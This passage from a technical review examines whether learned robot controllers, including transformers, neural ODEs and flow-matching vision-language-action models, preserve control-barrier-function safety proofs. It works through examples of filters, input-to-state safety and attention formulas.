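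The training loss penalizes scores with the wrong sign (they should be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones), scores that fall too fast from one step to the next, and disagreement between the two critics. The first two penalties imitate the conditions on a barrier function. The labels are easy to collect because the method treats only the last state of an unsafe demonstration as unsafe and leaves the states shortly before it unlabelled.

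At deployment, the system checks whether the predicted score of the next state is negative. If it is, gradient descent looks for a correction Δa that minimises

λ‖Δa‖ + max(−score, 0).

This is a soft constraint on a learned quantity. Suppose the score for the wall robot were exactly its margin after 0.1 seconds. Slowing down by 1 m/s would then improve a negative score by 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the penalty for the correction would exceed that improvement, so the robot would keep its unsafe speed. A smaller λ fixes this example, but gradient descent can still stop at a poor local minimum, and the score itself may be wrong. Training imposes the barrier conditions only on states from the demonstrations. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that for these reasons the method "might not guarantee safety".

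ConBaT was trained on one simulated racing track and tested in 128 runs per track. It had no collisions on the training track or on a second track, while the original transformer collided in every run on both. On a third track, ConBaT collided in 61.7% of runs. The collision-free results on the first two tracks were therefore not evidence of an invariant set that would hold on the third. The critic did adapt easily to new rules. After training on examples that labelled straight driving as unsafe, it made a simulated car follow curved paths along straight corridors, with the underlying transformer unchanged.

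*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) removes the correction at deployment. Its transformer receives the last 12 observations, including laser distance readings, and the actions between them. It adds its output to that of a simple controller that drives towards the goal.

1. The transformer predicts its own actions and the robot's states for the next six steps.
2. A learned critic h scores each predicted observation, and the training loss penalises any step at which h(next) < (1 − γ)h(current).
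3. A teacher uses the simulator to search for small corrections that satisfy this condition at all six steps. It includes slack variables for cases in which it finds none.
4. The transformer learns to reproduce the teacher's first correction.

After training, the transformer acts alone. Chauhan and Garg state the usual invariance theorem but do not prove in the main text that the trained transformer satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the safe set. Training reduces the average error on sampled states. The teacher may also have used slack, and the critic's examples of safe observations came from runs that stayed collision-free for the next 32 steps.

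The evidence for BarrierFormer is therefore a measured safety rate. Each figure in the table is the share of 96 simulated episodes that had no collision. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a known model to optimise a sequence of future actions at every step.

| Simulated system | BarrierFormer | MPC | ConBaT, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (controlled by acceleration) | 100% | 98.96% | 72.9% |
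| Dubins car (a simple steering model) | 97.92% | 97.92% | 64.6% |
| Crazyflie drone | 94.79% | 93.75% | 91.7% |

BarrierFormer about matches MPC and reportedly takes roughly 5 microseconds per step to compute, compared with 2,800 to 9,300 for MPC. Even the perfect score is consistent with a true collision rate of about 3%, and collisions generally became more frequent when Chauhan and Garg added obstacles. They tested their own reimplementation of ConBaT on tasks that Meng and colleagues didn't design it for, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

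Neither ConBaT nor BarrierFormer proves invariance for the policy it deploys. Where the plant's model and the obstacles' positions are known, an engineer could pass either transformer's output through a verified filter and recover the proof. Computation time is a weak reason not to do this, since the barrier filter in AEGIS took well under a millisecond per step. Adding a filter is harder in the setting BarrierFormer addresses, where the robot has no model at run time and sees only nearby obstacles, so the filter would lack the f, g and h that its constraint requires.

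## Placing learned components after the safe controller

BarrierNet's quadratic program has to be the last layer of its network because the safety theorem applies to the action that reaches the plant. Some designs nevertheless put a learned component after the safe controller. If the controller outputs k(x) and the later component turns this into N(k(x)), the theorem requires N(k(x)) to be in K(x), the set of safe actions. The controller's proof only establishes that k(x) is in K(x), so it doesn't by itself show that the combined system is safe.

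The later component can break the condition even if it only averages safe commands. Suppose a network smooths the wall robot's commands to protect the gearbox, so the speed v follows the command u with a one-second lag (v̇ = u − v). The robot starts at x = 5, moving at 2 m/s, and the filter always commands 0.5(x − 1). The robot crosses the one-metre line after 3.1 seconds and comes within 0.73 m of the wall. Each command was safe at the distance where the filter issued it, but the smoother applies part of it when the robot is closer. ABNet's averages avoid this problem because all its heads choose actions for the same state.

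An engineer can restore the guarantee by filtering the command again at the end, bounding how far the later component can change the command, or translating the constraint back through that component. Some later components preserve the guarantee without any of these fixes.

### Components that don't need a repair

A component that only reads the command can't affect the proof. For example, a language model might log each intervention or explain to an operator why the robot slowed down. The connection must be one-way, and the filter must never wait for the model. If the model and filter share a processor, a long explanation could delay the filter's next check beyond the permitted time step. A wrong explanation can also affect safety by changing h, for example if the model describes an obstacle as a curtain and the operator reduces the buffer distance in response.

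A component that changes the command is also harmless if the result always stays in K(x). At x ≥ 1, the wall robot can safely drive towards the wall at any speed between zero and the filter's command. A network that can only multiply this command by a factor between zero and one therefore needs no further analysis. Scaling the command this way wouldn't work for a plant that can't safely stop.

### Filtering again at the end

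If a verified filter follows the learned component, everything before that filter only proposes actions, so the proof for filtered proposals covers the whole system. The original filter, which comes before the learned component, is no longer necessary for the proof, but it may keep the component's inputs closer to its training data.

The extra computation is usually small, but the final filter must constrain whatever the learned component outputs. If a learned motor policy turns speed commands into wheel torques, the filter has to limit the torques, which requires a model of the motors and the load, a higher-order barrier function and a smaller safe set. If the policy runs inside a sealed motor drive, there may be nowhere to put a filter after it. The filter can also undo the component's work. When the smoother's lag leaves the robot moving too fast, the filter imposes the sudden slowdown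 that the smoother was supposed to prevent.

### Bounding the change to the command

Suppose the later component can add at most 0.2 m/s to the wall robot's speed. In the worst case, the robot drives at 0.5(x − 1) + 0.2 m/s, as it did when its distance reading was 0.4 m too long, and its resting point moves from x = 1 to x = 0.6. Lowering the filter's limit by 0.2 m/s restores safety but, like the margin for the reading, can make the robot stop farther away than necessary. It stops at x = 1.4 when the component adds nothing.

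The general result is *input-to-state safety*. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, consider a plant that receives k(x) + d instead of k(x), where d is a bounded disturbance. They call a set input-to-state safe if a somewhat larger set is forward invariant, and the size of the larger set depends on the bound on d. With α(h) = γh and a disturbance that lowers ḣ by at most ι, the barrier condition weakens to

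ḣ ≥ −γh − ι.

The right side is zero at h = −ι/γ, so h can't fall below that value if it starts above it. For the wall robot, ι/γ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 m. (*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) argues for the name "disturbance-to-state safety", because the input in question is a disturbance and not a control.)

A small disturbance can cause a large safety violation. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, with the safe set x ≤ 2. Without control, x decays towards zero from any positive start. But if a disturbance adds a constant 1 to the input when x = 2, x grows to infinity in about 0.7 time units, because the factor x² amplifies the disturbance as x grows. They fix this by adding ∇h·g, here −x², to the controller, so that the correction is stronger where the disturbance has more effect. Completing the square then gives ḣ ≥ −h − d²/4, so x can't exceed 2.25 when the disturbance d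 is at most 1.

This controller doesn't need a bound on d in advance, but it only protects the larger set. To protect the original set, an engineer who knows that ‖d‖ ≤ δ can demand a surplus:

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h) + δ‖∇h·g‖.

For the wall robot, the surplus is the 0.2 m/s above.

The bound δ needs its own evidence. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists actuator dynamics, delays, quantisation, saturation and noise as reasons a plant may not receive the commanded input, and treats finding the bound as an important step in the design. For some learned components, the architecture can guarantee a bound. If the output is the command plus 0.2 times the tanh of the network's value, it can't differ from the command by more than 0.2 m/s, whatever the weights are. A learned motor policy has no such guarantee, because the speed it delivers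 depends on the floor, the load and wheel slip. Its bound has to come from tests, which have the same weaknesses as tests for camera errors.

A single bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the smoothing example, the delivered speed exceeds the command by up to 0.64 m/s, so the general result guarantees only x ≥ −0.29, a point behind the wall. If the engineer knows how the smoother works, a better approach is to treat it as part of the plant and use a higher-order barrier function.

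Some large changes to the filter's command do little harm. If the later component always delivers 15% more speed than the filter commands, the robot moves at no more than 0.575(x − 1). This violates the condition for γ = 0.5 but satisfies it for γ = 0.575. The robot still never crosses the line, because the extra speed shrinks to zero together with the command.

### Translating the constraint back through a network

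An engineer can work out which inputs or weights would make a network's output safe, instead of correcting the output afterward. If the later component delivers 1.1u + 0.1, keeping the delivered speed below 2 m/s at x = 5 requires u below about 1.73. A deep nonlinear network has no such simple inverse. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called *invariance propagation* for one type of network.

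A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a network that computes a rate of change. Its output s follows

ṡ = f_θ(s),

where θ stands for the weights, and a numerical solver integrates this equation over time. The specification for the output is h(s) ≥ 0. Because s obeys a differential equation, the barrier argument applies with the network itself in the role of the plant.

If the last layer is linear, then ṡ = θz, where z contains the values from the last hidden layer. The barrier condition becomes

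∇h(s)·θz ≥ −α(h(s)).

At any moment, s and z are known, so this constraint is linear in the weights. A QP changes the trained weights as little as possible to satisfy it. Suppose a network with one output weight θ plans the wall robot's position, with s = 5, z = 1.5 and a trained weight of −2. The planned position would change at 1.5 × −2 = −3 m/s. The constraint requires 1.5θ ≥ −2, so the QP raises the weight to −1.33, which slows the approach to 2 m/s. The QP runs again at each integration step, so the weights change while the network is running.

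Weights in earlier layers pass through nonlinear activation functions, so the barrier condition is no longer linear in them. Xiao and colleagues therefore let these weights change gradually according to an auxiliary linear system. In its simplest form this is θ̇ = v, and the QP chooses v instead of θ. They define

ψ₁ = ∇h·f_θ + α₁(h)

and require ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0. By the chain rule, v appears only in the term (∂ψ₁/∂θ)·v, so the new constraint is linear in v. It is the same construction as for the robot whose motors control acceleration. A separate soft constraint pulls the weights back towards their trained values. Its slack doesn't affect safety, because the barrier constraint remains hard.

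For example, let the planned speed towards the wall be 3 tanh θ, with α₁(h) = 0.5h and α₂(ψ) = ψ. At s = 5 and θ = 0.5, the planned speed is 1.39 m/s, below the limit of 2 m/s. The condition still requires the weight θ to fall by at least 0.034 per second, because the limit falls as the robot approaches the wall. At θ = 3, the tanh curve is almost flat, so the same change in θ changes the planned speed only about one eightieth as much. Xiao and colleagues report a related problem in deeper networks, where vanishing gradients weaken the method.

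The QP can also change an external input I instead of the weights. If ṡ = f_θ(s) + g_θ(s)I, the barrier condition is linear in I. For other networks, an auxiliary system for the input restores linearity. This version fits the downstream problem most directly because the safe controller's command to the network that follows it can serve as I.

When the network's output controls a plant, the plant's model first turns the limit on the plant's state into a limit on the network's output. Invariance propagation then turns that into a limit on weights or inputs. The plant doesn't have to be affine in the control, but each stage adds derivatives. For the accelerating wall robot and a nonlinear layer, the barrier function has order four, because the robot contributes two, the neural ODE one and the auxiliary system one. The system must then start inside four nested sets.

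The theorems guarantee that the output will always meet the specification if it starts inside these sets and the condition continues to hold. They require continuously differentiable activation functions, a known specification and a choice of weights that can influence every output. They also assume that the condition is enforced continuously, but the algorithm enforces it by solving one QP per integration step. Xiao and colleagues claim that, unlike methods that check individual points, theirs also ensures safety between samples, but this still depends on a sufficiently small step.

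### Results and costs of invariance propagation

In the first experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons had to reproduce a spiral while avoiding two circular regions. The lowest value of h was −0.031 without the method and positive with it, whether the QP changed 6 weights or 100. Computation took about 2 to 8 times as long as with the plain network when the QP changed output weights, and about 8 to 19 times as long when it changed hidden weights.

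In the same experiment, filtering at the end was less accurate than filtering during integration. A safety filter after the neural ODE gave a mean squared error of 1.27, compared with 0.55 for the filter inside the integration loop and 0.44 for invariance propagation. BarrierNet inside the loop also reached 0.44, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the output while the network is still computing it, rather than from changing weights.

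In 100 simulated driving tests, a car used noisy lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to overtake another car. The network took 100 lidar distances as input, and the QP changed these distances. In the table, the margin is the squared distance between the cars minus a squared radius.

| Controller | Reported safety margin | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE alone | −17.26 | 0.46 |
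| Safety filter | 24.60 | 0.96 |
| BarrierNet | 7.69 | 0.34 |
| Invariance propagation | 1.83 | 0.36 |

All three safe methods kept the margin positive. Invariance propagation had the smallest margin, which Xiao and colleagues count as an advantage because the car made a smaller unnecessary detour, but its path error was about the same as BarrierNet's. The altered lidar distances make this network steer safely but no longer describe the road, so no other component should use them. The constraint used both cars' positions from other sensors, so the exact-state hypothesis still applies.

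None of these networks was a transformer, and even the driving network had only about 250,000 weights. The work needed to solve the QP grows with the cube of the number of variables. A transformer's last layer with 1,000 inputs and 7 outputs has 7,000 weights, and changing them all would take 343,000 times as much work as changing 100. An engineer could avoid this by changing only a few weights, or by using a closed-form solution when there are few constraints. A harder problem is that most transformers compute their output directly instead of integrating it, so the output can jump from one step to the next and the theorem doesn't apply. The form of a constraint translated back through attention also depends on the attention mechanism.

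### Barriers inside a VLA's flow matching

Some VLAs, including π0.5, generate actions by integrating a differential equation. This method, called *flow matching*, starts with random numbers and moves them along a learned velocity field, typically in ten steps, until they form an action chunk. The steps take place in *flow time*, while the policy is still computing the chunk. A proof of invariance in flow time therefore applies to the numbers in the chunk. It covers the robot's motion only if the finished chunk also satisfies a barrier condition for that motion.

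The last network step can undo every earlier correction. Suppose the chunk contains a single speed for the wall robot at x = 5, and the velocity field points straight towards 3 m/s. After nine of the ten steps, a correction sets the speed to 2 m/s. One tenth of the flow time remains, so the field's velocity is (3 − 2)/0.1 = 10, and the last step adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 m/s, returning the action to 3 m/s. A real network may head towards a different action after the correction, but nothing guarantees this. The proof holds only if a correction follows the last network step or the flow remains constrained until it ends.

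English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct π0.5 after every step, including the last.

1. They add up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's next ten positions.
2. They check the discrete barrier condition between each pair of consecutive positions.
3. If any check fails, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies all ten conditions.
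4. The network continues from the corrected chunk.

The correction after the last step works like an output filter for the whole chunk, and it alone determines whether the final actions meet the constraints. The earlier corrections let the network adapt the rest of the plan.

On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed the task in 81.62%, compared with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS. The difference in collisions is hard to interpret because English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while Hu and colleagues had AEGIS find the obstacle in camera images. When Park, Zhang and colleagues gave an output filter exact obstacle information, it avoided collisions in about 79% of episodes. The gain in task success is more impressive, especially on long tasks, where the success rate rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. This fits the idea that the network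 handles corrections better when it can respond to them, although exact positions may have helped too.

The remaining collisions show that correcting a chunk doesn't guarantee the robot's safety. As in AEGIS, the constraints cover only the gripper and assume that it moves exactly as commanded. They also treat obstacles as spheres. The optimiser solves a nonconvex problem and may fail to find a permitted chunk, and the published algorithm has no fallback if it does. The distance formula also tends to overestimate the distance to an obstacle, because it measures to a point on the gripper's ellipsoid that usually isn't the nearest one. If an obstacle's centre is 10 cm away along the gripper's 6 cm semi-axis and 15 cm away along its 12 cm semi-axis, the formula gives 9.4 cm when the true distance is 8.3 cm. That error uses up the entire 1 cm safety margin.

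Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, argue against constraining the early steps at all, because the robot never executes those intermediate paths. Their planner first generates a complete path without constraints. A second flow then refines it, while a QP at each step moves every waypoint towards the safe set. A slack variable relaxes the constraint at first but has no effect after flow time t_w. If b is the barrier value of a waypoint at that time and δ is the required margin, their theorem guarantees that the waypoint is safe by

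t_w + (δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ)),

where ε and ρ are design parameters. The flow ends at time 1, so the guarantee reaches the final path only if this value is at most 1. For a waypoint that falls short by 0.25, with ρ = 0.5 and t_w = 0.5, choosing ε = 4 gives 0.75, which is early enough. Choosing ε = 1 gives 1.5, and the flow may end with the waypoint still unsafe.

In 100 maze tests, the final paths met the required margin and had no large gaps between waypoints. When Yang and colleagues constrained flow-matching versions from the first step, 12% to 100% of tests produced such gaps, depending on the variant, because some waypoints got stuck at the edge of an obstacle. These gaps can also be unsafe, because two waypoints on opposite sides of an obstacle can each satisfy the constraint while the line between them runs through it. The theorem covers the waypoints but not the motion between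 them. A robot that follows the path imprecisely needs a further margin.

*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, an anonymous submission to *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, also provides some evidence from hardware. Its method merges the barriers for a whole chunk into one smooth function and enforces it during the flow. According to its project page, the chunk is forward invariant "in the denoising time", which is flow time. In more than 150 trials on a small robot arm, split between three methods, the safety rate was 100% for this method, 68.18% for a baseline with an external barrier filter and 15% for the unfiltered VLA. If about 50 of those trials used the new method, the 100% result is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 6%.

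## Choosing the attention mechanism and what linear attention preserves

An engineer might try to preserve a safety proof by restricting the transformer's architecture instead of adding a filter or a quadratic program. Linear attention is an obvious candidate because the barrier condition is linear in the action and linear attention removes the nonlinear softmax. But "linear attention" can refer to different formulas, which preserve different properties.

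### Three attention formulas

A query q reads from n stored tokens with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ. Softmax attention returns a weighted average of the values:

o = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the number of entries in the query.

*Unnormalised linear attention* uses the score q·kᵢ itself as the weight:

o = Σ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ = Sq, with S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ.

The matrix S is the layer's whole memory, and each new token adds one term to it. In theoretical papers such as *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026), "linear attention" usually refers to this version.

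*Normalised linear attention* passes queries and keys through a function φ with positive outputs and divides by the sum of the scores:

o = Sφ(q) / (z·φ(q)), with S = Σ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ and z = Σ φ(kᵢ).

A common choice of φ is ELU + 1, which turns an entry a into a + 1 if a is positive and into eᵃ otherwise. Some designs keep φ but drop the denominator, so a claim about linear attention should state whether the weights are normalised.

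Suppose the wall robot is at x = 5, where the limit is 2 m/s, and its last layer combines two candidate commands. The first is to drive towards the wall at 2 m/s (value 2, key 1), and the second is to back away at 1 m/s (value −1, key −0.5). Both are safe. For a query of 1, softmax gives them weights of 0.82 and 0.18, and the robot drives towards the wall at 1.45 m/s. Normalised linear attention with ELU + 1 gives 1.30 m/s. Unnormalised linear attention uses the weights 1 and −0.5. The negative weight turns the command to back away into an extra 0.5 m/s towards the wall, so the robot drives at 2.5 m/s and exceeds the limit.

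The table compares the three formulas on the properties that a safety proof may need.

| Property | Softmax | Unnormalised linear | Normalised linear, positive φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average of safe actions is safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output stays within the range of the values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-attention has a global Lipschitz bound | No | No | No |
| With a fixed memory, an output limit is a linear constraint | No | Yes, on q | Yes, on φ(q) |
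| Memory has a fixed size | Only with a fixed window | Yes | Yes |

### Averaging safe actions

Xiao and colleagues proved for ABNet that an average of safe actions is safe if the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Softmax weights meet this condition for every query and key, and so do normalised linear attention weights with a positive feature map φ. Any attention mechanism with positive, normalised scores meets it, whether or not the mechanism is linear.

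Dividing by the sum is not enough if scores can be negative. Scores of 1 and −0.9 sum to 0.1, so the normalised weights would be 10 and −9, and the two commands above would produce 29 m/s. Code that protects against division by a tiny number can also change the sum of the weights. *Variational Linear Attention* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) replaces any denominator below 0.0001 with 0.0001. In ordinary normalised attention, this would make the weights sum to less than one, which can make a required retreat too slow.

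The values must also be safe for the current state. Attention usually reads from past tokens, and a past command may no longer be safe, as with the smoothed commands in the previous section.

An ordinary transformer layer also changes the weighted average after computing it. The layer multiplies the heads' outputs by a learned matrix, adds its own input, and sends the sum through a feed-forward network. Any of these steps can turn safe actions into an unsafe one. The averaging argument works only if the weighted average goes to the plant unchanged.

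### Bounded outputs and sensitivity

If every stored speed lies between 0 and 2 m/s, softmax attention returns a speed in that range, however many tokens it reads. Unnormalised linear attention has no such limit. If the robot waits in one place for 100 seconds and stores ten identical tokens per second, the output is 1,000 times what one token would give, so a contribution of 0.01 m/s becomes 10 m/s. With either normalised formula, 1,000 copies give the same output as one.

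Large inputs also affect the unnormalised formula more than they affect softmax. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so multiplying every token by 10 multiplies each of the three by 10 and the unnormalised output by 1,000. The softmax output may also change, but it can't exceed ten times the largest original value. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) divides the linear sum by the number of tokens. This removes the growth with length, but the output still grows with the cube of the inputs, and weights can still be negative.

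A bounded output can still change very quickly. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound. A one-dimensional example with three tokens, whose values are 0, R and −R, shows why. The query, key and value maps leave these values unchanged. The token at zero has the same score with every token, so its output is their average, which is zero. If this token moves slightly, its scores shift towards one of the distant tokens, and its output changes at a rate of 2R²/3 + 1/3. That rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

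Removing the softmax still leaves no global bound on how fast attention's output can change with its input. With the same maps, unnormalised self-attention on a single token x returns x³, whose slope is 3x². The rate of change grows more slowly in normalised linear attention with ELU + 1, but it is still unbounded. If one token is at the origin and two others are at distance R along different positive axes, moving the first token can change its output at a rate of about R/2 when R is large.

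The lack of a global bound doesn't rule out using any of these formulas in a safety proof. The theorem for control barrier functions requires the controller to be Lipschitz only on the states the theorem covers, and pixel values or sensor readings have a limited range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, collects bounds for softmax attention on limited sets of inputs and notes that they grow with sequence length and input size. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses local bounds for the same reason.

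The size of the bound matters when an engineer uses it to set a margin. If a camera error can move the network's input by 0.01, a bound of 1 m/s per unit of input limits the change in speed to 0.01 m/s. A bound of 6,667 m/s per unit would allow a change of 67 m/s, which is too large for a useful margin. For a particular trained network, a neural network verifier can often compute a tighter range.

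The comparison changes when the stored keys and values are fixed and only the query varies. With scalar keys, the softmax output changes per unit of query by at most a quarter of the product of the key range and the value range. If the values are speeds between 0 and 2 m/s and the keys lie between −1 and 1, this bound is 1 m/s per unit. For unnormalised linear attention, the bound is the norm of S, which can grow with every token.

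### Constraints that stay linear

Linear attention does have one useful property for control. If S is fixed, the output u = Sq is linear in the query, so a barrier condition a·u ≥ b becomes

(Sᵀa)·q ≥ b.

A QP can then find the nearest query that gives a safe action, much as invariance propagation finds safe weights or inputs. Suppose S is the row (1.5, 0.5) and the network proposes q = (2, 1), which would give an output of 3.5 m/s. At x = 5, the QP changes the query to (1.1, 0.7), which gives exactly 2 m/s.

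With softmax, the safe queries may not form a single connected set. Suppose the robot is at x = 2, where the limit is 0.5 m/s, and the memory holds the speeds 0, 3 and 0 with keys −1, 0 and 1. A query of zero gives the average, 1 m/s. The output meets the limit only if the query is below about −1.57 or above about 1.57. The midpoint between two safe queries can therefore be unsafe, so a QP can't express this constraint.

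Normalised linear attention also allows a linear constraint, although its output isn't linear. Because the denominator is positive, multiplying by it doesn't reverse the inequality. For a speed limit L, the condition becomes

(S − Lz)·φ(q) ≤ 0,

where S is now a row of numbers. ELU + 1 can produce any positive vector, so the QP can choose φ(q) and then recover q. However, if every stored speed exceeds the limit, every average does too and the QP has no solution. Unnormalised attention can always reach zero speed by setting the query to zero.

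This property no longer holds if the query token also enters the memory. In ordinary self-attention, a token adds its own key and value to the memory S before its query reads from S. Suppose S starts at 1 and the query, key and value maps all leave the token x unchanged. The output is then x + x³. An engineer who treated the memory as fixed would allow x = 2 under a limit of 2 m/s, but the layer would output 10 m/s.

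Two published constructions prevent the query token from contributing to the attention output as a source. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask that gives the token zero weight, and Liang and Lai arrange the input so that the token's value is zero. Even then, the constraint is linear only in the query of the last attention layer, because earlier layers contain nonlinear feed-forward networks and normalisation steps.

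### The memory as part of the controller's state

A transformer with memory can issue different commands at the same distance from the wall, depending on what it has stored. A proof for the closed loop must therefore cover the plant's state and the controller's memory together. Linear attention makes this combined state easier to write down because its memory, S, has a fixed size. With 32 entries per key and value, S contains 1,024 numbers however long the controller runs. Standard softmax attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the sequence. Pandey and Singh estimate that a 32-layer model of width 4,096 needs about 52 GB to store the keys and values for 100,000 tokens.

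Softmax attention also has a fixed-size state if it reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. For example, the transformer that Chauhan and Garg trained uses the last 12 observations. A fixed-size state can still be hard to analyze. The grid-based reachability studies described earlier used three state variables, so a grid over 1,024 memory entries is infeasible.

A fixed-size memory can still hold numbers that grow without limit. In Pandey and Singh's test of standard linear attention, the norm of the memory S reached about 1,600 after 1,000 tokens. If a token with a non-zero contribution keeps repeating, no bounded set of memories is invariant.

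A simple remedy is to shrink the old memory at each step:

Sₜ = βSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with 0 < β < 1.

If every new term has a norm of at most 1 and the memory S starts at zero, the norm of S never exceeds 1/(1 − β), which is 100 for β = 0.99. But the same decay that keeps S bounded also shrinks older terms. At ten tokens per second, an obstacle the robot saw ten seconds ago has only 37% of its original weight in the memory.

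Normalised attention can produce a bounded output even if S is unbounded, since S and z grow together. But computers add the terms with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. At ten tokens per second, an entry that grows by 1 with each token would stop changing after 26 seconds. The memory should therefore use a more precise format or decay over time.

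### Instability during training

Dividing by the sum of the scores makes normalised linear attention a safe average, but can also make it hard to train. Suppose two tokens each have a score of 0.01, and therefore a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 0.01 increases its weight to 0.67. With softmax, the same change would increase the weight only to 0.5025. As the linear scores approach zero, the sensitivity of the weights to changes in the scores grows without limit.

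*Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) reports that a linear transformer with ELU + 1 features failed early in all three training runs of a large protein model because its gradients exploded. In a second setting, where tokens could also attend to later tokens, training failed after about 125,000 steps. These results cover one architecture from 2020, and later designs have improved on it.

*The Devil in Linear Transformer* (2022) traces poor training to the gradients of the denominator. Removing the denominator alone greatly reduced performance because the attention weights became unbounded, so the paper also normalises the layer's output. This stabilised training, but the output is no longer an average of the values. If such a layer produced the robot's commands, rescaling its output could turn a slow, safe command into a fast one.

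Other evidence on the denominator is mixed. *ReGLA* (2025) cites earlier work finding that summing positive scores could cause instability on long inputs, and other work that dropped the denominator without losing performance. Its experiments suggest that some normalisation still helps training even when φ keeps the scores bounded. Because some linear-attention layers omit the denominator, an engineer who takes one from an efficient language model can't assume it computes a weighted average.

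Exploding gradients stop a training run, but they don't show that a successfully trained controller is unsafe. A deep network can be unstable even when each layer's output is bounded. If all tokens are identical and the value map leaves them unchanged, softmax attention returns the token itself. Adding the layer's input then doubles the token, so 12 such layers would multiply it by 4,096. Practical transformers prevent this by normalising between layers. Alcalde Zafra, Ji and Zuazua (2026), in *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics*, proved a related result for an idealised transformer with a continuum of tokens. If the parameters are constant, their values determine whether the spread of the tokens settles or becomes infinite in finite time.

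### No safety theorem for linear attention alone

There appears to be no published theorem that linear attention by itself preserves a controller's safety proof, and the general claim is false. In the example at x = 5, unnormalised linear attention combined two safe stored commands into an unsafe one.

Two narrower claims hold, though they follow from short derivations rather than a published theorem about transformers. The first, which combines ABNet's averaging theorem with the attention formulas, is that softmax and positive normalised linear attention preserve safety if they average actions that are safe in the current state and nothing changes the average afterwards. This gives no reason to prefer linear attention over softmax.

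Linear attention does have an advantage when the memory is fixed, because a limit on its output then becomes a linear constraint on the query or its features. But the layer doesn't enforce that constraint, so the safety proof depends on the QP that does. A conventional filter on the output would usually be simpler and would work with any attention mechanism. Constraining the query is worthwhile mainly if later computations depend on the query.

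### Transformers with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep the softmax but change the layer around it. For a query x and context tokens yᵢ, their attention layer returns

x − η Σ wᵢAyᵢ,

where the softmax weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(x·Ayᵢ). The same matrix A determines the scores and the values. This makes the layer one step of gradient descent on a convex function of x, the logarithm of the average of exp(x·Ayᵢ). A gradient step of this kind never moves two queries farther apart if η is at most 2/M, where M is the largest possible value of ‖Ay‖².

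For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with A = 1, M is 100 and η can be at most 0.02. At x = 0, the slope of the layer with respect to the query is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7 = −0.33, and its absolute value is below one, as the theorem requires. The feed-forward layers have a similar form and also never increase the distance between two inputs. A stack of these layers therefore has a Lipschitz bound of one with respect to the query, for any number of context tokens. The designer must track the range of inputs from layer to layer, because each layer's limit on η depends on it.

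The bound for changes in the context is finite but can exceed one, and it depends on the input range and the number of layers. This weaker bound applies if a camera error changes every token.

Restricting a network in this way could leave it unable to represent useful functions. Furuya and colleagues prove that, on a bounded, closed set of inputs, their transformers can approximate as closely as desired any real-valued function that has a Lipschitz bound of one in the query and any chosen bound in the context. The wall robot's speed limit, 0.5(x − 1), belongs to this class. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

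A Lipschitz bound doesn't imply safety. A network that always outputs 3 m/s has a Lipschitz bound of zero but still drives the robot into the wall. Approximating a safe controller isn't enough either. The engineer must also subtract the largest approximation error from the output, as with a learned component that changes the filter's command.

The bound is useful for dense testing, which works for the speed command as it does for a camera's error. Suppose the network's speed command changes by at most 1 m/s per metre. The speed limit changes by 0.5 m/s per metre, so the gap between them changes by at most 1.5 m/s per metre. If an engineer tests the network every 2 cm, every state in the tested range is within 1 cm of a test point. The network then meets the barrier condition throughout that range if its command is at least 0.015 m/s below the limit at each test point. The range from 1 m to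 5 m takes 201 tests. With six state variables, the same spacing would take about 66 trillion, so this approach suits only small problems.

### Linear attention with a controlled memory

Pandey and Singh address the growing memory instead. (They abbreviate Variational Linear Attention as VLA, but it has no connection with vision-language-action models.) Their layer first uses the memory to predict the value that belongs to a new key, and then stores only the prediction error:

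Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁k̂ₜ)α̂ₜᵀ.

Here k̂ₜ is the key scaled to length one, and α̂ₜ is the unit vector along which the layer writes the correction. A second matrix steers α̂ₜ away from directions the layer has used recently, to protect older information. After 1,000 tokens, the norm of S was still below 15, compared with about 1,600 for standard linear attention.

The method also recalled 24 key–value pairs almost perfectly in a test where standard linear attention scored 7.4% and DeltaNet, an earlier error-correcting design, scored 1%. However, it is faster than softmax attention only above about 43,000 tokens, so a robot controller that reads a few dozen observations would gain no speed from it.

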